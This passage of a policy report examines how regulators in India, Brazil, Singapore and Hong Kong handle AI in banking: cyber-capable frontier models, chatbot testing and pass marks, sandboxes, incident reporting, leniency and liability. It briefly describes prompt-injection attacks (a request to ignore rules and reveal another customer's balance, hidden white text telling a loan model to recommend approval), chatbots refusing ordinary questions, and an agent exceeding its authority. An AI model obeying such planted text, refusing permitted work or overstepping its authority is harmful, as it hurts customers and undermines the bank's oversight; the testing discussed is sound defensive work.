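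| Store audit trails securely | Investigators can follow the money even if an intruder tries to delete the records | Records don't bring the money back |
| Fix flaws in good time | Attackers have fewer ways in | The text gives no number of days |
| Hire an independent tester to try to break in at least once a year | The bank learns about weaknesses that its own staff missed | A lot can change in a year |

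The requirements on separation and keys are the most valuable because they limit what an attacker can do after finding a flaw that nobody knew about, however capable the attacker's model is.

The yearly test has become the most outdated requirement. A bank that passed one in February 2026 learned how well it withstood the tools available then. In April, a model took over the UK institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models could take over its hardest network. The council could keep the yearly outside test and add weekly automated scans and a repeat test whenever the tools improve sharply. Brazil could also use CERT-In's repair times to define "in good time", and India could make Brazil's separation of payment systems a binding requirement.

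### Who can use the strongest models

Anthropic limited access to Mythos so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. This aim is reasonable, but early access helps only the organizations that receive it. Within ten days of the announcement, the Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs were asking for access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). India's national payments operator also tried to get access, together with a few banks.

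In early June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for access to Mythos, from about 50 partners to between 150 and 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Kotak Neo's *India Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Programme As Mythos AI Access Widens* (2026). Fewer than ten were Indian, across banking, finance, telecoms and cybersecurity, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). By comparison, the RBI's 2025 survey alone covered 612 institutions. India had waited eight weeks for access, and by then OpenAI had released a model with similar abilities.

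Days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic on national security grounds from giving any foreign national access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The Indian partners had joined to use an earlier version, Mythos Preview, but the order showed how quickly a government could overrule a developer's decision to share its models.

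The rules have since loosened. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable is available to the public with strong cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model. A large Indian or Brazilian bank with its own security team has a fair chance of qualifying, but a co-operative bank with two IT employees probably doesn't, and would struggle to use the results anyway.

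Even an approved bank may face obstacles in its own country. The RBI requires payment firms to keep transaction data in India, while Anthropic ran Mythos on its own controlled servers in the United States. Indian officials pressed for the company's models to run inside the country, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. But a bank can look for flaws in a program without using customers' data, by testing a copy filled with invented accounts. It is harder to decide whether the bank should send its program code abroad, because the results would list its weaknesses.

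### Defending a bank without them

Lack of access matters less for software that thousands of companies use. If an approved partner finds a flaw in a common operating system, the maker publishes a fix, and a bank in Nairobi can install it the same day. The bank is more exposed through programs that only it or a few local banks use, because no partner abroad will check those.

A regulator that can get only a few places in a programme like Glasswing should therefore consider giving some to shared suppliers. Giving five places to large banks would mostly protect those five banks, while giving one to a supplier like C-Edge could protect all the small Indian banks that use its software. India's first group of partners did not include its major IT services companies, although they build and run software for many banks. Aldasoro and colleagues give an economic reason for public involvement: firms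 search too little for flaws in shared code because the firm that finds a flaw pays for the search, while everyone who uses the code benefits.

Banks without access to the most capable models can still use ordinary ones, including open-weight models run on their own computers to keep their code in-house. These models will miss some flaws. If a bank's payment program has 40 serious flaws and its model finds 20, fixing those 20 is worthwhile, but an attacker with a better model may find some of the others. The bank should prepare for such an attack by isolating its payment systems, limiting how much money it can send in an hour and keeping clean copies of its software offline.

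Supervisors can test this preparation without a frontier model. India's CERT-In trained 300 officials from more than 55 financial institutions in one week in October, and a smaller country could run a similar exercise with its neighbours. An examiner could pick five critical fixes from the previous month and ask when the bank installed each one. The examiner could then ask the bank to rebuild one important system on an empty machine, and time the rebuild.

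## Testing before launch, reporting failures and assigning liability

A bank's chatbot is hard for a supervisor to judge, because most of its answers will be right and the wrong ones are just as well written. The supervisor can learn about the wrong answers from the bank's tests before launch, the failures it reports afterwards, and customer complaints.

### What to test

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore, covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and manipulation by users. A test of the imaginary bank's chatbot might look like this, with illustrative pass marks:

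| Test | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What does it cost to repay a loan after 18 months? | No serious error in 300 questions |
| Invented facts | What is the annual fee on a card the bank doesn't sell? | Admits it doesn't know in at least 98 of 100 cases |
| Bias | The same question from a customer aged 25 and one aged 70 | Answers differ no more than two runs of one question do |
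| Local languages | The repayment question in Odia, spelled the way people type it | The same as in English |
| Manipulation | A request to ignore the rules and show another customer's balance | No leak in any attempt |
| Needless refusals | An ordinary question about opening an account | At most 5 in 100 |

The bank needs the last test because a chatbot that refused every question would pass the tests for invented facts and manipulation. Changi Airport ran this kind of test in a Singaporean pilot, counting how many of the refused requests its application should have handled, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

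An applicant could manipulate the loan-drafting tool in another way, by adding a line of white text to her company's accounts that tells the model to recommend approval. The credit officer wouldn't see the text, but the model would process it. IMDA recommends testing for such hidden instructions separately from attacks that a user types in.

A bank will have to write most of its own test questions. Testers in the Singapore pilot rarely used ready-made question sets, except to check for harmful content, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). No public set includes questions about this bank's fees. IMDA is developing tests of general facts about Singapore and Southeast Asia, but these won't help a bank whose customers write in Odia or Swahili.

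A faulty application can also give the right answer. IMDA's example is one that answers correctly even though its search step retrieved irrelevant documents. If the bank's chatbot took a fee from an old schedule and the fee had not changed, it would pass the test but quote the wrong fee after the next price rise. The tester should therefore check which document the chatbot used.

IMDA advises organisations to set pass marks before they see the results, so that they don't adjust the marks to fit. They can compare an application with the people who do the job now. If call-centre staff misquote 2% of fees, a chatbot that misquotes 1% is an improvement, though it may repeat one mistake thousands of times. Some failures should be unacceptable however rare they are. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 test prompts and by default requires 95% of responses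 to be safe. An application could pass with 80 unsafe responses, so organisations have to investigate even a single serious failure, such as harmful specialist advice, whatever the overall score.

### How many questions are enough

Before buying the chatbot, the bank tested it on 300 questions, and it answered all of them correctly. This gave about 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than 1%, assuming the questions were a random sample of those customers ask. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher error rate, the chance would be smaller.

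A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of questions:

| Questions answered with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size are enough to reveal a badly built chatbot, but not to show that a good one is safe at scale. The imaginary bank's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week, so a serious error rate of 1% would mean 100 seriously wrong answers. A single serious error among the 300 test answers would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%.

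Some common shortcuts make a test look larger than it is. If the bank splits its 300 questions across six languages, it has only 50 in each, and the error rate in Odia could be almost 6% even if the test finds no failures. Asking 60 questions five times each also produces 300 answers, but it mostly measures whether the chatbot is consistent. The calculation also applies only to questions like those in the sample, so it is little help in predicting whether a determined attacker will find a wording that works.

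The two most popular ways of marking answers in the Singapore pilot were human review and a second language model acting as judge. An AI judge can mark thousands of answers overnight, but IMDA warns that it can be inconsistent between runs, give longer answers higher marks and share the weaknesses it is supposed to detect. If a judge detects only 80% of serious errors, 300 answers with nothing flagged leave a possible error rate of about 1.25%, compared with 1% if it detected them all. The bank can estimate the judge's error rate by having staff mark a sample of the same answers.

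Testing has to continue after launch, partly because suppliers change their models. The RBI committee recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, at least every six months for medium- and high-risk uses. For low-risk uses, it would accept one round before launch. It also wants supervisors to have access to the findings so they can see what went wrong as well as the final score.

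### What banks have published about their tests

Banks rarely publish how their systems performed, so smaller institutions have few examples to copy. Singapore's MindForge toolkit, the industry guidance that accompanies MAS's guidelines, includes 23 pages of case studies from DBS, the private bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. Yeo (2026) reports in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* that DBS tracks all its AI models in a central repository and assesses each use for materiality. DBS introduced its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, in phases, with human oversight and strict data controls.

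These controls are sensible, and a bank setting up its first AI committee could learn from them. But Yeo's account contains no error rates, sample sizes or failed tests, so a bank can't use it to judge whether 300 questions are enough to test a chatbot. MAS intends to update the toolkit's main handbook as practice matures and to reflect its supervisory expectations, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The handbook would be more useful if it included an account of a failed test.

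Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), runs a sandbox where banks develop and test generative AI with shared computing power and feedback from supervisors. Ten banks tried 15 uses in the first round, which ran from early 2025 to that October. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes what they learned.

Preparing the data often took at least as long as adapting the model. Careful instructions reduced invented facts but didn't eliminate them, so banks added document search and further training for important uses. One bank found that its product names led the model to make errors after training, so the bank had the model write placeholders and filled in the names and values from a live database.

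Another bank wanted a model to decide whether a news item or record referred to its customer or to someone else. The model could answer "not sure", but it used that label badly because its training data contained too few ambiguous cases. The bank added a threshold that sent uncertain cases to compliance staff, and used their decisions to improve the model. A bank that relies on a chatbot to flag uncertain answers needs to test that ability separately.

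One bank used a model to draft reports of suspected money laundering. With better instructions alone, the drafts scored below 0.02 on two measures of similarity to reports written by experts, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the model was trained on 1,000 examples, its drafts scored above 0.86. Both measures compare wording, so a draft that copied the experts' style but got one account number wrong would still score well, even though an investigator needs the correct number.

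The sandbox also produced a good design for a bias test. A bank asked its chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for one detail, such as the customer's age or nationality. It masked those details in the answers before comparing them, so that a word like "elderly" wouldn't itself count as a difference. The bank assessed more than 500 results, but the HKMA's account gives no scores.

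One suggested remedy for bias is less convincing. A filter would change a question about whether a product suits "an elderly retiree" to one about a person with low risk tolerance and a fixed income. This is meant to prevent assumptions based on age, but the new wording is itself based on the assumption that elderly people have low risk tolerance.

The HKMA said the sandbox had "conclusively demonstrated" the technology's potential. Its main evidence is that banks cut the time needed for some reports by 30% to 80% and users rated 86% of outputs favourably. Those are good reasons to continue, but the HKMA had chosen the 15 uses from more than 40 submissions, and the headline results don't include a rate of serious errors. Users can also rate a draft highly without noticing that a figure in it is wrong.

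The HKMA (2025) announced a larger second round that October, with 27 uses from 20 banks. By August 2026, the insurance and pension regulators had joined an expanded version, according to the Hong Kong Government.

India's proposed AI sandbox would resemble Hong Kong's. The RBI committee wanted it to offer computing power, data and models to banks, technology firms and their suppliers, with time limits and clear exit conditions. It would not relax any rules, so firms that want to test a product on real customers without meeting every rule would still apply to the RBI's existing sandbox. The committee also suggested a fund of ₹5,000 crore (about $570 million at the time) for shared data, computing and innovation, plus ₹1,000 crore a year for five years.

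Brazil's central bank has run a general sandbox since 2021, where firms test new financial products under temporary permissions. In 2023, the data protection authority began preparing a separate sandbox for AI and personal data. Neither authority appears to have published results on generative AI in banks comparable to Hong Kong's. The main public benefit of a sandbox is that other banks can learn from the participants' mistakes. If the results aren't shared, public money mainly supports a few firms' product development.

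### What counts as an AI incident

Testing can't find every fault, so supervisors also need to hear about failures. The RBI committee defines an AI incident as an event in which a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably and may cause harm or breach safety, fairness or privacy. Its examples include a credit model biased against a group of applicants, a fraud model that criminals have learned to evade, and an agent that exceeds its authority.

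The definition needs a threshold. Language models behave somewhat unpredictably every day, and without one the bank's chatbot alone could produce 100 incidents a week. The bank would overwhelm the regulator with reports or, more likely, decide for itself what to leave out. Reports would be more useful if they covered changes or patterns, such as the jump from 1% to 12% in wrong answers about early repayment, along with any single failure that cost a customer a lot of money or exposed private data.

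The committee's sample form fits on one page. It records when the incident happened, when the bank detected it, what the system was for, which model and vendor were involved, what went wrong, who was affected, the estimated impact, the suspected cause and what the bank did about it. The two dates are especially valuable because the gap between them indicates whether the bank's controls work. A bank that takes four months to detect wrong fees, rather than a day, has probably been relying on complaints.

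The form has no field for the number of customers affected, the money they lost or the compensation they received, so "high" impact could mean 20 customers at one bank and 20,000 at another. The suggested entries for the model, such as "GPT" or "Llama", are names of whole model families. If six banks reported wrong answers in the same week, the RBI couldn't tell from those entries whether they had all received the same update. Asking for the exact version, as in the AI inventory, would let the RBI warn every other bank that uses that version.

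The committee suggests that the deadline for reporting an incident should depend on its severity, but doesn't set specific limits. A reasonable rule might be one day for an incident that is still harming customers and a month for one the bank has already fixed. The first report can be short, because a bank that has to explain the cause before reporting will report late.

### Leniency for a first failure

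The RBI committee's proposal would always require a bank to compensate customers for losses caused by its AI. However, a first failure would not automatically lead to full supervisory action if the bank already had safeguards such as incident reporting, analysis of causes, red teaming and independent audits. This leniency would not apply if the bank repeated the failure, didn't fix it or had been grossly negligent.

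The main argument for leniency is that firms hide mistakes when reporting them leads to a fine. Suppose 100 banks each have one AI failure a year. If 20 report it when they expect a penalty and 60 when they don't, leniency triples the number of failures the regulator learns about, and banks that haven't yet had the same problem can avoid it. The committee also fears that punishing every error would push developers to restrict their systems until they were useless.

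The committee took its inspiration from aviation. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The comparison is helpful, but banks have weaker reasons to report than pilots do. NASA removes the names and has no power to punish anyone, whereas an Indian bank would report to an authority that can. Pilots also risk their own safety when something goes wrong on a plane, but when a bank's chatbot goes wrong, the customers bear the loss unless somebody finds and compensates them.

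Compensation alone may not give a bank enough reason to be careful. Suppose a $50,000 test would prevent a failure that has a 20% chance of happening and would cost customers $400,000. The expected loss is $80,000, so the test is worth running. But if only a quarter of the affected customers notice and claim, the bank expects to pay $20,000, and skipping the test saves it money. A fine would correct this, unless the regulator granted leniency unconditionally.

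The proposal's value therefore depends on its conditions. A bank that skipped the test shouldn't qualify, and an examiner should read the test itself before accepting that the bank had safeguards, because a red-teaming report is easy to buy. The regulator should also require the bank to search its logs, find everyone affected and pay them without waiting for claims. In the example, the bank would then expect to pay the full $80,000 and would have good reason to run the test.

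The meaning of "first failure" is also unclear. A bank that replaces its vendor could argue that the count restarts with the new chatbot. If one faulty update reaches 50 banks, each can call the failure its first, though the last bank affected may have had weeks of warning. The fairest approach is probably to count failures by type of harm, and to stop treating a failure as a first once the regulator has warned the industry about it.

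### How a customer gets redress

The customer who was told that early repayment would cost $50 but was charged $100 will normally complain to the bank first. If the bank rejects the complaint or doesn't reply within 30 days, an Indian customer can go to the RBI's ombudsman free of charge. Singapore has a dispute resolution centre for financial customers, and Brazilians can use small claims courts.

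A customer who complains about what a bank's chatbot told her may have no proof unless she took a screenshot, while the bank has the log of the conversation. Brazil's Consumer Defence Code allows a judge to shift the burden of proof to the company when a consumer's claim is plausible or she is at a disadvantage. The bank would then have to show what its chatbot told her. Regulators elsewhere could get much of the same effect by requiring banks to give customers a copy of any chat on request, and by treating a missing log as evidence in the customer's favour.

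A refused borrower is in a weaker position because she may not know that a model was involved, and her loss is hard to value. If another bank lends her $10,000 a month later at a rate two percentage points higher, the loan costs her about $200 more a year, and few people would pursue a claim for that amount. The more realistic remedy is a new decision by someone who hasn't seen the first draft.

The bank should pay its customers without waiting to resolve any dispute with its vendor, and can then try to recover the money from the vendor. Suppose 200 customers each received a quote that was $50 too low and the bank honoured every quote, at a cost of $10,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $6,000, the bank bears at least $4,000 even when the vendor was entirely to blame.

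### Whether supervisors can do the work

All of this assumes that the supervisor has staff who can read a test report. A central bank with three AI specialists, each working about 220 days a year, would have 660 working days for examinations. If examining one institution takes two specialists a working week, they could examine 66 a year and would need about nine years to cover 600 institutions. If about a quarter of those institutions use AI, as in the Brazilian survey, examining only that group would take a little over two years, and most of the models would have changed by then.

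The RBI committee recommends continuous training for supervisors, standard checklists for AI examinations and possibly an AI institute for the financial sector. Checklists would let generalists do more of the examining. For example, an examiner with no technical training can write 50 questions from a bank's published fee schedule and check how the bank's chatbot answers them. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, the examiner has a 92% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and can then ask why the bank's own test missed it.

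Supervisors can also use AI. MAS has long had a program called Apollo that helps its investigators analyse suspicious share trading. A language model could read hundreds of AI inventories and incident reports and pick out those that mention the same supplier. But the supervisor would then face the same problems as the banks it examines. It would need to know where the model runs, because the files are confidential, and it would get no warning if the model missed a serious report. Testing the tool on 300 old reports before relying on it would help the regulator judge the tool and, even more, work out what to ask banks.

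Any central bank can download Project Moonshot, a free, open-source program from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation that runs tests like those in IMDA's guidelines. Neighbouring regulators could share the work of writing good test questions, which is the most expensive part. For example, Kenya and Tanzania both have banks that serve customers in Swahili, so one set of Swahili questions about savings, loans and mobile payments would cover much of the testing in both countries.

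### The enforcement record

As of December 2026, no financial regulator in India, Brazil or Singapore appears to have announced a penalty against a firm for a generative AI failure, and no reported court ruling there seems to settle who is liable for such a failure. MAS's 2024 review of banks led to published observations, and the restrictions on DBS and Kotak Mahindra concerned IT in general.

The few public cases come from richer countries, and most involve older kinds of AI or firms outside banking:

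| Case | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Justice, credit scores, 2023 | A German credit bureau's automated score strongly influenced lenders' decisions | Producing the score can itself count as an automated decision |
| Air Canada, 2024 | A chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare refund | The airline had to pay about C$800 |
| Two US investment advisers, 2024 | They made false claims about using AI | Penalties of $400,000 in total |
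| Earnest, a US student lender, 2025 | Massachusetts alleged that its AI underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage | A $2.5 million settlement |

A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The ruling doesn't bind a court in São Paulo or Mumbai, but the same argument from a bank would probably fail there too.

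The European ruling could matter more for lending, because the Brazilian, South African and Kenyan provisions on automated decisions may not apply to a loan decision that an officer signs. The European court looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score. If courts in those three countries took the same view, the provisions would apply even when an officer signs, if that officer approves nearly every draft unchanged.

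The lack of penalties is weak evidence that the systems are working, because supervisors usually deal with a bank's weaknesses in private and customers may not know that AI was involved. A regulator could make the record more informative without naming banks by publishing each year how many AI incidents were reported, how long the banks took to detect them, and how much they paid back.
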